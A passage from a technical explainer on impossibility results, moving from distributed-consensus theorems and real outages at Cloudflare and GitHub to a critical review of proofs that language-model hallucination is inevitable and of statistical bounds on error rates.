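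Raft's designers measured the effect of randomizing election timeouts by repeatedly crashing the leader of a five-server cluster under conditions that encouraged split votes. With identical timeouts, the cluster consistently took more than ten seconds to elect a new leader. Adding five milliseconds of random variation cut the median to 287 milliseconds. With 50 milliseconds of variation, the slowest of 1,000 trials took 513 milliseconds.

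Shortening the timeouts to 12 to 24 milliseconds cut the average time to elect a leader to 35 milliseconds. With even shorter timeouts, a healthy leader had trouble sending its messages in time, and the other servers called unnecessary elections. Engineers who shorten a timeout get faster recovery from real crashes but also more false alarms.

The proofs cover the protocols, not the code that companies run. Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, reported in 2026 that it had found bugs in implementations of the Raft protocol, whose formal specification leaves out many practical details. The company warns that engineers often can't reproduce such bugs, which leaves many of them unexplained.

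### When a cluster could not keep a leader

Losing liveness mattered in an outage on 2 November 2020 at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites. *A Byzantine failure in the real world* (Lianza and Snook, 2020) is its engineers' account of the outage. A network switch partially failed for six minutes, and one of the systems it affected was a three-server cluster running etcd, a data store that uses Raft.

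Server 1 lost contact with server 3, the leader, but both could still communicate with server 2. Because server 1 no longer received the leader's messages, it kept calling elections and voting for itself, while server 2 kept voting for server 3. The cluster couldn't accept new data during the elections, so it was read-only until the switch recovered.

The six minutes without writes led to six hours and 33 minutes of trouble with Cloudflare's dashboard and its API, the interface through which customers' programs manage the service. Cloudflare's database software used etcd to track which databases were healthy. Two groups of databases could no longer report that their main copy was working, so the software promoted a replacement in each. A defect then forced it to rebuild all the other copies. One group handled logins, and without those copies it couldn't keep up with the load. At times a quarter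 of API requests failed, and the dashboard was up to 80 times slower than usual.

The promotions themselves lost no data, so the system kept the guarantee its designers cared about most. The designers had been proud that the software could promote a replacement within a minute. After the outage, Lianza and Snook concluded that, for at least one database, automatic promotion might do more harm than the failures it was meant to fix, and the company changed the settings.

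The outage also showed that people had overestimated Raft's liveness. According to the protocol's original description, quoted in a post on dotat.at, such a system stays available as long as any majority of the servers can communicate with each other and with clients. Servers 2 and 3 were a majority and could communicate, yet the cluster had no stable leader.

Lianza and Snook first called the fault Byzantine, a term for computers that behave arbitrarily or send contradictory information. Protocols that survive such behaviour are more complex, and the two engineers argue that a simple protocol with a known, rare weakness is often safer than one that is hard to build correctly. Readers then pointed out that the switch had only lost messages, a much milder fault. Dwork and colleagues had shown that, under partial synchrony, a protocol needs no more computers to survive lost messages than to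 survive crashes. Treating the fault as Byzantine could have led Cloudflare to adopt a much more complex remedy than it needed.

### Letting copies of the data disagree

Timeouts and coins help with consensus, but they can't get round another well-known theorem. In 2000 the computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured that a web service can't combine consistency, availability and tolerance of network partitions. Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved a precise version in 2002, now known as the CAP theorem after the initials. They used the following definitions:

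- Consistency: the system behaves as if there were only one copy of the data, so a read that begins after a write has finished returns that write or a later one.
- Availability: every request that reaches a working server eventually gets a response.
- Partition tolerance: the other two guarantees hold even if the network loses any number of messages between servers.

Under the CAP theorem, no system in an asynchronous network can guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance together. The proof needs only two servers. Suppose one is in London and the other in Sydney, and the network loses every message between them. A customer changes her address on the London server. Availability requires that server to confirm the change without waiting for Sydney. Someone then asks the Sydney server for her address. It also has to respond, but it hasn't received the change, so it gives the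 old address, which violates consistency.

The 1985 theorem assumes that every message eventually arrives, while this one allows messages to be lost for good, so a timeout doesn't help. Gilbert and Lynch proved that the conflict remains even if the servers have clocks and know how long a successful delivery can take. After waiting that long, the Sydney server can tell that a message is missing, but it still doesn't have the new address.

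Designers have to choose between consistency and availability only during a partition. The rest of the time, a system can have both. The theorem is often summarised as "pick two out of three", which is misleading because designers can't choose whether cables fail. The theorem also defines availability more strictly than people usually do. If a partition separates two servers of a five-server Raft cluster from the other three, the three can continue to serve everyone who can reach them. The cluster still counts as unavailable, because the two isolated servers are working but can't complete requests.

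An MIT course FAQ explains why Raft doesn't let those two servers continue alone. The two might change their copy of the data while the other three change theirs, and the copies would no longer match. To let a minority continue, designers have to assume that servers can tell exactly which others are dead, or change what clients can expect from the system.

Google's database Spanner gives up availability during a partition, and the loss has been small. In 2017 Brewer, by then at Google, reported that Spanner was available more than 99.999% of the time for users inside the company, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. Google runs its own network with many redundant links, so partitions are rare, and a company without such a network can't assume the same result. Consistency also slows down every write, because Spanner waits until the write's timestamp is guaranteed to be in the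 past on all its clocks. In 2012 Google put the uncertainty of those clocks at one to seven milliseconds.

Amazon gave up strong consistency in Dynamo, the data store behind its shopping carts, so that customers could add items even during a failure. Dynamo provides eventual consistency, which means that if people stop making changes and the servers can communicate, all copies end up the same. The guarantee has no deadline, and reads can return old data in the meantime.

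If two copies of a cart change separately, Dynamo keeps both versions and the shopping cart program merges them. The merge never loses an item that a customer has added, but a deleted item can come back. Amazon's engineers reported in their 2007 description of the system that over 24 hours, 99.94% of requests found exactly one version of the cart. They attributed the occasional increases in conflicting versions mainly to automated programs making many changes at once, not to failures. Over two years, 99.9995% of requests to Dynamo received a successful response in time.

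Eventual consistency does little harm only where the application has a sensible way to repair conflicts. If a deleted item reappears in a shopping cart, it is a minor nuisance, since the customer can delete it again before paying. But a merged record of a bank transfer or a stock of medicines could be wrong without anyone noticing.

GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, ran into such a conflict on 21 October 2018. During maintenance, its main data centre on the US East Coast lost its connection to the rest of the network for 43 seconds. In that time, according to InfoQ (2018), the East Coast databases accepted changes that they had not yet copied to the West Coast.

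GitHub used a program called Orchestrator to decide which database should accept changes. GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) explains that Orchestrator made these decisions through Raft, and that during the network partition it began to move leadership away from the isolated data centre. New changes then went to the West Coast. A BYU summary of the analysis points out that each coast now had changes the other lacked, so GitHub couldn't simply switch back. Users saw outdated and inconsistent information, and the service was impaired for 24 hours and 11 minutes.

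Raft had worked as intended in choosing where changes should go. But GitHub had not used it to store the changes themselves, so Raft's guarantee of agreement didn't cover them. In *Analyzing the GitHub outage*, a software blogger contrasts the incident with the argument that guaranteeing consistency reduces availability very little because partitions are becoming rare. Spanner's record supports that argument for a company with Google's network. GitHub had given up some consistency, and a partition of less than a minute caused a day of repairs.

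## Checking which questions a theorem covers

An impossibility theorem covers only certain questions, so a practitioner should check whether the questions people ask a system are among them. The broadest theorems about hallucination come from computability theory, the study of what programs can work out given unlimited time and memory. Xu and colleagues state that their result holds regardless of a model's design, training data or prompts.

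### What counts as hallucinating

Xu and colleagues treat a language model as a program that accepts any string of text and always returns another string. During training the model receives examples, each consisting of a string and the output that the ground truth function, *f*, gives for it. If *h*<sub>*i*</sub> is the model after *i* examples, the model hallucinates with respect to *f* when:

for every *i*, there is a string *s* such that *h*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*) ≠ *f*(*s*).

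Under the theorem's definition, a model hallucinates unless it reaches a stage of training at which it is right about every possible string, including ten pages of random letters. A model that reaches that stage does not count as hallucinating, even if it made a million mistakes earlier in training.

In other respects the definitions favour the model. It can have any finite number of examples, all of them correct, and as much time as it needs. Real training takes place under worse conditions, so these assumptions strengthen the result, as the assumption of a reliable network does in the 1985 consensus theorem.

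### Constructing a truth that defeats every model

The proof uses diagonalization, a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Suppose there are only three models and three questions:

| | Is a shark a mammal? | Is 7 a prime number? | Does the Sun orbit the Earth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **No** | Yes | No |
| Model B | No | **Yes** | Yes |
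| Model C | Yes | Yes | **No** |
| Constructed truth | Yes | No | Yes |

Reversing each answer on the diagonal, shown in bold, gives a truth under which all three models make an error. Model A gets the shark question wrong, Model B the question about 7, and Model C the question about the Sun, so no row above the last one can match this truth.

In reality, Model A answers all three questions correctly. It counts as hallucinating only because, under the constructed truth, sharks are mammals, 7 is not prime and the Sun orbits the Earth.

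The method also works for an infinite list of models and an infinite list of strings. Xu and colleagues list each model once for every stage of its training, so further training doesn't exempt it. A model's answers depend on its training examples, which come from the truth that the proof is still constructing. This isn't circular, because the proof settles the truth one string at a time, and the list is ordered so that the proof settles every example a trained model needs before it reaches that model.

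A small change to the construction makes every model on the list wrong about infinitely many strings. The true answer to the tenth string must differ from the answers of the first ten models, the true answer to the eleventh from those of the first eleven, and so on. The tenth model is then wrong about every string from the tenth onwards, so it can be right about at most nine. Real models are right about far more than that, which is another sign that the constructed truth differs from the one people ask about.

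Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, also set out to prove that every model makes infinitely many errors, but they contradict only one model per question, so they need to pick each model infinitely often. For question *k* they pick the model whose number is the remainder when *k* is divided by *k* + 1. That remainder is always *k*, so each model is picked only once and the proof establishes only one error per model. Picking the models in the order 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on would fix the proof.

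Mohsin and colleagues conclude that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". Even the repaired proof wouldn't support that, because a model can be wrong on infinitely many questions that still make up a tiny share of the questions people ask.

### The order of "for every" and "there is"

With the quantifiers in order, the three main theorems of Xu and colleagues are:

- Theorem 1: For every list of models that a program could print out, there is a computable truth such that, for every model on the list and every stage of its training, there is a string that the model gets wrong.
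- Theorem 2: For every such list, there is a computable truth such that every model on the list, at every stage of its training, gets infinitely many strings wrong.
- Theorem 3: For every computable model, there is a computable truth such that the model, at every stage of its training, gets infinitely many strings wrong.

Theorems 1 and 2 apply, for example, to all models that run in polynomial time, meaning their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Xu and colleagues put all existing language models in this group. The theorems show that there is a single set of correct answers for which every model in the group makes errors. Theorem 3 covers every computable model, but the set of correct answers may differ from model to model.

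No theorem could show that every computable model errs on the same computable truth, because the program that computes that truth would itself be one of the models and would never be wrong. Suzuki and colleagues use a single truth on which every computable model errs, so no computer can compute that truth.

People sometimes explain these theorems using a different problem. In *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Gumaan (2025) explains the diagonalization result by saying that a model may guess when asked about a rare fact it has never seen. Models do this, and Kalai and Vempala's statistical theorem is about such cases, but the diagonalization argument doesn't depend on whether a fact is rare. The questions in the table are about facts found in any encyclopedia.

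### From the formal world to the real one

Xu and colleagues can extend their result from a formal world to the real one only if somebody cares about the ground-truth function that the model fails to match. Someone who asks whether sharks are mammals wants to know about sharks, so a model that says no has made no error that matters to them, even if a function exists that gives the answer yes.

Their most concrete example has the same weakness. The task is to sort strings, which they describe as an abstraction of ranking films or putting events in chronological order. After the model has learned how some of the strings compare, it has to say which of two new strings comes first. In the proof, the opposite order is then defined as correct. But the earlier comparisons don't determine how the new strings compare, so a person could only guess too.

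A defender of the argument could reply that someone might ask about the constructed truth directly. It is computable, so a user could paste in a program that computes it and ask what the program outputs for a certain string. That is a real question, but it is about what a program does, and the right answer doesn't depend on which model the user asks. Showing that errors are inevitable on such questions requires a different argument, based on what programs can't decide or can't decide quickly enough.

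The theorems also depend on letting the truth be any computable function. In an appendix, Xu and colleagues prove that if the truth comes from a list that a program could print out, some model can learn it perfectly from a finite number of examples. The model can go down the list, cross off every candidate that contradicts an example, and answer according to the first one left. If the truth is fiftieth on the list, any earlier candidate that differs from it will eventually contradict an example.

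A designer who knows the range of possible truths can relax the assumption behind the theorem. However, the system may then be wrong if the truth lies outside that range, and the method may be far too slow to use.

A real model may not have learned a task that it could learn in principle. Xu and colleagues asked five models from 2023 and 2024 to return a particular character of a string, which a simple program can do perfectly. None of the models reliably returned the fifth character of strings with 256 or more characters, and the theorem can't explain those errors.

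### Exemptions

A model that never answers is exempt, as the first section explained, but declining only some questions doesn't exempt a model. Once it answers a question outside its training data, the proof can construct a truth that contradicts the answer.

The exemption for models with an outside knowledge base, which also covers programmed rules, applies only if the outside source is right whatever the truth happens to be. A model with a fixed database attached doesn't qualify, because it is still a computable system and diagonalization can produce a truth that contradicts the whole system. Adding a second language model to check the first one's answers doesn't qualify either, because the two together are a larger computable model.

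Finally, the definitions allow only one correct output for each input string. That suits an arithmetic problem but not a request for a summary, which can have many good answers. Suzuki and colleagues allow a set of acceptable answers. Their example is the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that the usual axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove. A model asked whether it is true can correctly answer that those axioms don't settle it. Diagonalization still works with multiple acceptable answers, because the set can be constructed to exclude whatever the model says.

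### Questions that no program can always answer

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Several papers, including *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025), use the halting problem as a ground truth that nobody constructed to contradict a particular model.

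Mohsin and colleagues give a short proof that any computable model that answers every halting question with yes or no must be wrong infinitely often. If a model were wrong about only 50 cases, someone could list the right answers to those 50 in a table and use the model for the rest. The table and the model together would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, regards this as a standard fact about computation because it applies to any system that must answer, not just language models. If the system may abstain, the theorem instead limits how many questions it can answer without error. Imamura also stresses that this is a worst-case result and does not estimate how often real systems hallucinate.

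Results on real programs can differ greatly from the worst case. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 2,328 tasks from a software verification competition. The models had to say whether each C program stops for all inputs. The study used F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalize both false alarms and missed cases. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 0.98 for programs that always stop and 0.97 for those that can run forever.

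When GPT-5 correctly answered that a program could run forever, it gave a valid proof only 41% of the time. Sultan and colleagues also found that performance fell as programs got longer. An engineer can't infer from Turing's theorem that a model will be bad at this task, or from these scores that it will do well on every program.

### The argument that a model could generate anything

Banerjee and colleagues try to get from the halting problem to errors on every subject. Their argument has four steps:

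1. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, can simulate any computer program. No program can therefore decide, in general, whether a language model will stop generating text.
2. A model therefore can't know in advance how long its output will be or what it will contain.
3. Since it can't check its output before generating it, it could generate anything.
4. Some of the things it could generate are false, so there is always a nonzero probability of a hallucination.

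The argument fails at the first step for ordinary chatbots. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, collects results showing that transformers can simulate every program with no limit on their chain of thought, the intermediate text they write before answering. But companies limit how much a model can write, so anyone can find out whether such a model stops by running it until it reaches the limit.

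The third step fails even without a limit, because not knowing how long an output will be doesn't mean that the output could be anything. For example, suppose a program runs some other program and prints the letter "a" after each step. There is no general method for predicting whether it will stop, but it will never print a "b".

Banerjee and colleagues also claim that models can't reliably find a fact in their data. To prove this, they let the amount of data grow to infinity and treat finding a fact as a problem about what an arbitrary program accepts. But a program can look at every entry in a finite database.

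Another of their proofs concerns a model that says some true facts are missing from its training data. If the statement is false, the model has hallucinated. If it is true, they still count it as a hallucination because the training data can't verify it.

They illustrate the argument with a prompt that asks for a five-word sentence. The chatbot has to put "Exactly five more words left" before the sentence, a similar announcement for ten words before that, and so on until no more will fit. Since another announcement always fits, the full answer is infinitely long and has no first word. All the chatbots they tested responded badly, but a person couldn't write out the full answer either. A good response would explain why the task never ends.

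### Questions that take too long

Limits on computing time lead to results that apply to real machines. One example from Xu and colleagues is the task of listing every string of *n* letters that uses only *a* and *b*. There are 2<sup>*n*</sup> such strings, which is more than 10<sup>30</sup> for *n* = 100. A computer writing a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years. The correct answer is the same for every model, and anyone could ask for the list.

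A question can also have a very short answer that takes too long to find. Presburger arithmetic deals with statements about the whole numbers from 0 upwards that use only addition and comparison, such as "every number is either even or one more than an even number". Imamura points out that a program can decide whether any such statement is true, so the argument from the halting problem doesn't apply. But Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that any such program needs at least 2<sup>2<sup>*cn*</sup></sup> steps for some statements of length *n*, where *c* is a positive constant. If *c* were 0.1, some statements of 100 symbols would take at least 2<sup>1024</sup> steps, which is more than 10<sup>308</sup>.

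Other examples on the list depend on the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. One is deciding whether some of the numbers in a given set add up to a target. If the conjecture is true, polynomial-time models must fail on some cases of this problem.

How much a model can compute depends on how much it may write before it answers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, show that transformers that can take a polynomial number of intermediate steps solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. (This, like the next result, is about yes-or-no problems.)

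*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that if the number of reasoning steps a model may take grows as *n*<sup>2</sup> with the input length *n*, raising that limit to *n*<sup>2.1</sup> makes more problems solvable. The same is true of any reasonable limit that grows at least as fast as the input. So whatever rule a company uses to limit a model's reasoning, some solvable problems will remain out of reach, but the proof doesn't show whether anyone needs to solve them.

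Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, claim that models reach their limit much sooner. They estimate that a model performs about *N*<sup>2</sup> × *d* operations on a prompt of *N* tokens (words or pieces of words), where *d* is how many numbers represent each token. For one small model and a prompt of 17 tokens, they count about 109 billion operations. They conclude that a model can't correctly do any task that needs more operations than this formula gives.

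But that is roughly the computation needed to generate one token, and a model that writes a thousand tokens repeats it about a thousand times. Their formula also contradicts one of their examples. They argue that multiplying two large matrices (grids of numbers) is beyond a model because the standard method takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> operations for grids with *n* rows and *n* columns. But just writing the two grids into the prompt takes at least 2*n*<sup>2</sup> tokens, for which their formula allows at least 4*n*<sup>4</sup> operations.

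The paper makes a similar mistake about lists of strings. No model can write out an exponentially long list, but the paper extends this limit to the question of how many strings the list would contain, which a short formula can answer. It also counts a correct answer as a hallucination if the model did not carry out the full computation, so a model that used the formula could be right and still hallucinate by the paper's definition.

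Sikka and Sikka doubt that long chains of thought let models exceed the limit, partly because the token budget is too small for many complex tasks. This objection is sound for listing 2<sup>100</sup> strings, but it doesn't justify a limit based on a single token, since Merrill and Sabharwal show that additional steps let a model solve more problems.

A time limit doesn't explain every failure on a task that eventually becomes hard. Xu and colleagues tested whether models could list all strings of a given length, and saw the failures as confirming their theory. GPT-4 Turbo listed all 64 strings of six letters made from *a* and *b*, but failed all three attempts to list the 128 strings of seven letters. Yet it gave a longer answer correctly when it listed all 243 strings of five letters made from *a*, *b* and *c*, then failed at the same task with *x*, *y* and *z*. Changing the letters doesn't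 change the amount of computation, so something other than a time limit must have caused that last failure.

Mohsin and colleagues show that limited memory also matters, using a counting argument much like the one about compressed files. There are 2<sup>1000</sup> ways to answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, but fewer than 2<sup>901</sup> programs of up to 900 bits. Nearly all sets of answers are therefore too complicated for a program that small to reproduce. This is a real constraint when the answers follow no rule, as with people's birthdays, but a short program can be enough when they do.

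### Can infinitely many errors be negligible?

Suzuki and colleagues reply that infinitely many errors can have a total probability arbitrarily close to zero. Their training method works for every possible truth, including those no computer can compute. They assume that users' questions and training questions come from the same fixed probability distribution, and that each training question comes with an acceptable answer.

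The method is rote memorization. The program stores every training question with its answer. If a user asks a stored question, the program returns the stored answer, and otherwise it returns an empty string. With enough examples, it will have stored nearly everything that people are likely to ask. Suzuki and colleagues use this program only to prove that a suitable method exists, and they don't recommend building it.

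The trouble is how many examples "enough" turns out to be. Suppose questions use 27 characters, the 26 letters and a space, and most of them are no longer than 20 characters, the length of "capital of australia". If *δ* is the share of longer questions, the proof asks for about

(27<sup>21</sup> / *δ*) × ln(27<sup>21</sup> / 2*δ*)

examples. The factor 27<sup>21</sup> alone is about 1.1 × 10<sup>30</sup>. For an error rate below 1% with 99% confidence, *δ* has to be under 0.5%, which brings the total to more than 10<sup>34</sup>. Large language models train on trillions of tokens, and a trillion is only 10<sup>12</sup>.

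A cleverer training method can't avoid the problem if the truth could be anything. When the answers follow no pattern, knowing some of them doesn't help predict the rest. There are about 4.4 × 10<sup>28</sup> strings of up to 20 characters. Suppose a designer knows nothing about the questions except this maximum length, and has examples for no more than half of the strings. The no-free-lunch theorem, which Suzuki and colleagues adapt, shows that any training method will then have an expected error rate of at least 50% for some truth and some distribution of questions.

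Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of data is huge. They add that real models need less, because real language has patterns that a model can learn. But their proof doesn't use these patterns, since they wanted to answer Xu and colleagues without assuming anything about the truth. They say it is hard to find an assumption that is true of natural language and simple enough for a proof.

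Xu and colleagues proved that no model that learns only from examples can be right about every string whatever the truth turns out to be. Suzuki and colleagues proved that such a model can still have an error rate close to zero, though their guarantee requires far more data than anyone could collect. They conclude that when hallucinations cause trouble in practice, the data or the algorithm is at fault. This is strictly correct, but every existing training set is too small by the standard of their proof, so the conclusion doesn't help an engineer decide what to fix.

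They also argue that very rare errors are negligible in practice, as they are in information theory, where a compression scheme may lose a few improbable messages. They accept that this depends on the application. It also depends on who asks the questions. An attacker who finds one question a model gets wrong can ask it repeatedly, just as a hostile scheduler can choose the worst delays for a consensus protocol.

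A practitioner building a chatbot that answers questions about a railway timetable can set aside the diagonal theorems and the halting problem, because there are finitely many trains and a simple program can look each one up. Turing's theorem does apply to a tool meant to tell customers whether any program they upload will ever stop.

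## Checking how large the error bound is

The statistical theorems give an error rate for at least some kinds of facts, so an engineer needs them to know whether to expect one wrong answer in a million or one in three. Kalai and Vempala started with an estimate of how much a training set leaves out, then showed that a model that closely imitates its training text must produce falsehoods in place of most of what is missing.

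### Estimating what is missing

Suppose a training set mentions birthdays ten times: Ana's four times, Ben's three times, and Carla's, Dev's and Eve's once each. If we remove one mention at random, there is a 3/10 chance that it is Carla's, Dev's or Eve's, and then the other nine mentions don't include that birthday. If all ten came independently from the same source, the removed mention is statistically no different from one that arrives later. So the next mention has about a 3/10 chance of being of a birthday that isn't in the training set.

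This is the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. The singleton rate (here 3/10) estimates the missing mass, which is the share of future mentions that concern facts absent from the training set. If fact *i* has probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, the expected singleton rate in *n* examples is the sum of *p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>*n*−1</sup> over all facts. This sum is exactly the expected missing mass after *n* − 1 examples, and one example makes little difference in a large training set.

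Two mistakes are easy to make when calculating the singleton rate. One is to divide by the number of people instead of the number of mentions. Three of the five people above appear only once, so dividing by people gives 60%, but the correct rate is 30%. The other is to count copies as separate mentions, when the estimate needs independent ones. Duplicating every document would reduce the singleton rate to zero without giving the model any more facts to learn from.

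### The 2024 bound

A model that imitates its source should produce new birthdays as often as the source does, which is about 30% of the time in the example. But it doesn't know any new birthdays. If nothing distinguishes the true ones from the false ones, nearly all the birthdays it produces in that 30% will be wrong. Kalai and Vempala prove that, with probability at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

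Here *n* is the number of training documents, and "facts / falsehoods" is the number of true statements of the relevant kind divided by the number of plausible false ones. Miscalibration is measured by grouping statements to which the model assigns similar probabilities, then comparing the model's probabilities with the source's average for each group.

They make four main assumptions:

- Each document contains at most one fact.
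- The training documents contain no falsehoods.
- There are far more plausible falsehoods than facts.
- Given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and the source is expected to mention them equally often.

The second assumption favors the model, because real training data contain falsehoods, which would normally make a model worse. The first assumption may not, since Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that models might hallucinate less when documents contain several facts, in which case their bound would not apply. They also prove versions of the bound that allow some unseen statements to be more likely than others, up to a fixed factor.

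Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so the third term of the 2024 formula is 300/364, or 82%. Unless the singleton rate is higher than that, the formula gives no information about birthday errors, however large the training set is. It works better for statements with many details, such as who ate what, where and when, because these can be false in far more ways. It covers only text that a model generates without a prompt, and it does not account for abstention.

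### Turning a model into a judge

Kalai and colleagues addressed prompts and abstention in their 2025 preprint, which became the *Nature* paper of April 2026. They compared generating text with the simpler task of judging whether a given text is valid.

Imagine a quiz in which half the items are valid texts, drawn from the same source as the training data, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can serve as the judge, because it assigns a probability to every text. Let |V| be the number of valid texts and |E| the number of errors. The judge accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and rejects it otherwise. The theorem is:

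err ≥ 2 · err<sub>iiv</sub> − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text generated by the model is an error.
- err<sub>iiv</sub> is the share of quiz items that the judge gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right.
- δ is the difference between how often the model and the source produce texts above the judge's threshold.

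Suppose the source mentions 1,000 people equally often, and each text gives one person's birthday. There are 1,000 valid texts and 364,000 erroneous ones. The model has learned 800 of the birthdays and gives each one the correct probability, 1/1,000. It spreads the remaining 20% of the probability evenly over all 365 dates for the other 200 people. Each of these 73,000 texts has a probability of 1/365,000, which is just below the threshold of 1/364,000, so the judge rejects them all.

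The judge classifies every error correctly but rejects the 200 true birthdays that the model hasn't learned. These are a fifth of the valid half of the quiz, so err<sub>iiv</sub> is 10%. The model and the source both produce texts above the threshold 80% of the time, so δ is zero. The theorem therefore gives an error rate of at least 20% − 0.3%, or 19.7%. The actual rate is 364/365 of 20%, or 19.9%.

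The proof deals separately with the two kinds of mistake a judge can make. The judge accepts an error only if the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|. Each error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, because the errors share half of it equally. The model therefore generates the errors the judge accepts at least twice as often as they appear in the quiz.

The share of the source's output that falls below the threshold is exactly twice the judge's error rate from rejecting valid texts. The model produces texts below the threshold at the same rate, to within δ. Very few of them can be valid, since there are at most |V| valid texts among them, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest are errors.

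With prompts, the ratio becomes the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong ones. A question about a birthday has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so the ratio is 2/364.

### Why δ is small after pretraining

The inequality holds for every language model, but it is only informative if δ is small. Pretraining tends to make δ small. Developers pretrain a model by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log *p̂*(*x*) over texts *x* from the source, where *p̂*(*x*) is the probability the model gives to *x*. The loss is high when the model gives real text low probability.

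Suppose a model puts 90% of its probability on texts above the threshold, but only 80% of the source's output is there. We can multiply the probabilities of those texts by a factor *s*, then rescale all probabilities to total 1. At *s* = 1, the loss changes at a rate of 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, which is δ. Making *s* slightly smaller would therefore reduce the loss, so training has not reached a minimum. Kalai and colleagues conclude that δ should be small in any model flexible enough to make this kind of adjustment.

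A small δ is a weak requirement, because a model that gives every possible text the same probability has a δ of zero even though almost all of its output is errors. Anyone with access to both the model and its training text can estimate δ by drawing samples from each and comparing how many lie above the threshold.

Outsiders usually have to rely on related measurements. OpenAI found that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning (training with rewards), but less closely afterwards. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested written answers, counting answers with the same meaning as one answer. Even base models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. A model tuned with direct preference optimization, which trains it on people's choices between pairs of answers, was significantly miscalibrated.

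*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) points out that earlier evidence for calibration at the level of meaning came from short answers that took only one step to reach, so an engineer shouldn't assume that a base model is equally well calibrated when it writes a long report.

### The bound for birthdays

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues turn the inequality into a bound based on the singleton rate, sr. With *N* training examples and 364 wrong dates per person, it holds with probability at least 99% that:

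err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

The following table gives the result for a singleton rate of 20% and a δ of zero.

| Training examples | Deduction for sample size | Lower bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3 points | None (the result is negative) |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 1 billion | 0.5 points | 18.9% |

The usual summary, that a singleton rate of 20% means at least 20% errors, is therefore close to the truth only for very large training sets. The bound doesn't rise above zero until the training set has about 330,000 examples. A company that trains a model on 10,000 records can't conclude anything from the bound, though the model may still get a fifth or more of the birthdays wrong.

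Kalai and colleagues also show that the bound can't be improved much. With a billion examples, one method produces a perfectly calibrated model with an error rate of at most 20.0%, so no lower bound that applies to every calibrated model can be higher than that.

The bound also falls by one percentage point for each percentage point of δ, so a δ of 19% would reduce it to zero even with a billion examples.

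The singleton rate has to be calculated for the kind of fact in question. Nearly all the world's capitals appear many times in training data, so their singleton rate is about zero and the bound is uninformative. The dates in obituaries may have a high rate, because many obituaries appear only once. One average for the whole training set would hide this difference. Few outsiders can calculate these rates for commercial models, because companies rarely release the training data, but a team that trains a model on its own documents can count the singletons itself.

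### Which models have to hallucinate

The 2025 preprint states that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". Its counterexample is the program from the first section, which answers using a database and a calculator and abstains on everything else.

In the example with 1,000 people, suppose such a program states only the 800 birthdays it knows and says "I don't know" the other 20% of the time. All of its output is above the threshold, compared with 80% of the source's, so δ is 20% and the bound no longer implies any errors. The program never makes a mistake, but it imitates its source poorly, because the source also gives birthdays for the other 200 people.

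Even for base models, calling errors "inevitable" is too strong unless the theorem's other conditions hold. A base model that matched its source perfectly would make no errors if the source contained none. Kalai and colleagues rule out such a match because it would take an impractically large amount of training data.

Poor calibration alone doesn't protect a model from errors. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, keep the 2024 assumptions that facts are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, but drop the assumption of calibration. They consider only the probability that the model assigns to statements outside its training data. With 364 falsehoods for every fact, at least 99.7% of that probability is expected to go to falsehoods, however well the model is calibrated. A miscalibrated model that keeps generating new birthdays will therefore keep getting them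 wrong. The database program avoids these errors because it never produces a new claim.

Das and Srivastava also point out that the 2024 framework counts a statement as a fact if the source of the training text could produce it. If the source is Wikipedia, a true statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain counts as a hallucination. This makes little difference for birthdays, but a model that correctly worked out a new chemical formula would be hallucinating by this definition.

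### Facts with a pattern, and errors without singletons

New scientific claims don't fit the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, because existing knowledge makes some much more plausible than others. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) replaces this assumption with a group of promising claims, each with a probability between α and β of being true. Among a model's new claims from this group, the expected ratio of discoveries to falsehoods is between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β).

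Suppose 20% of a model's output consists of promising new claims, each with a 50% chance of being true. Then about 10% of the output is false and 10% is new and correct. If the claims were as arbitrary as people's birthdays, nearly all of that 20% would be false.

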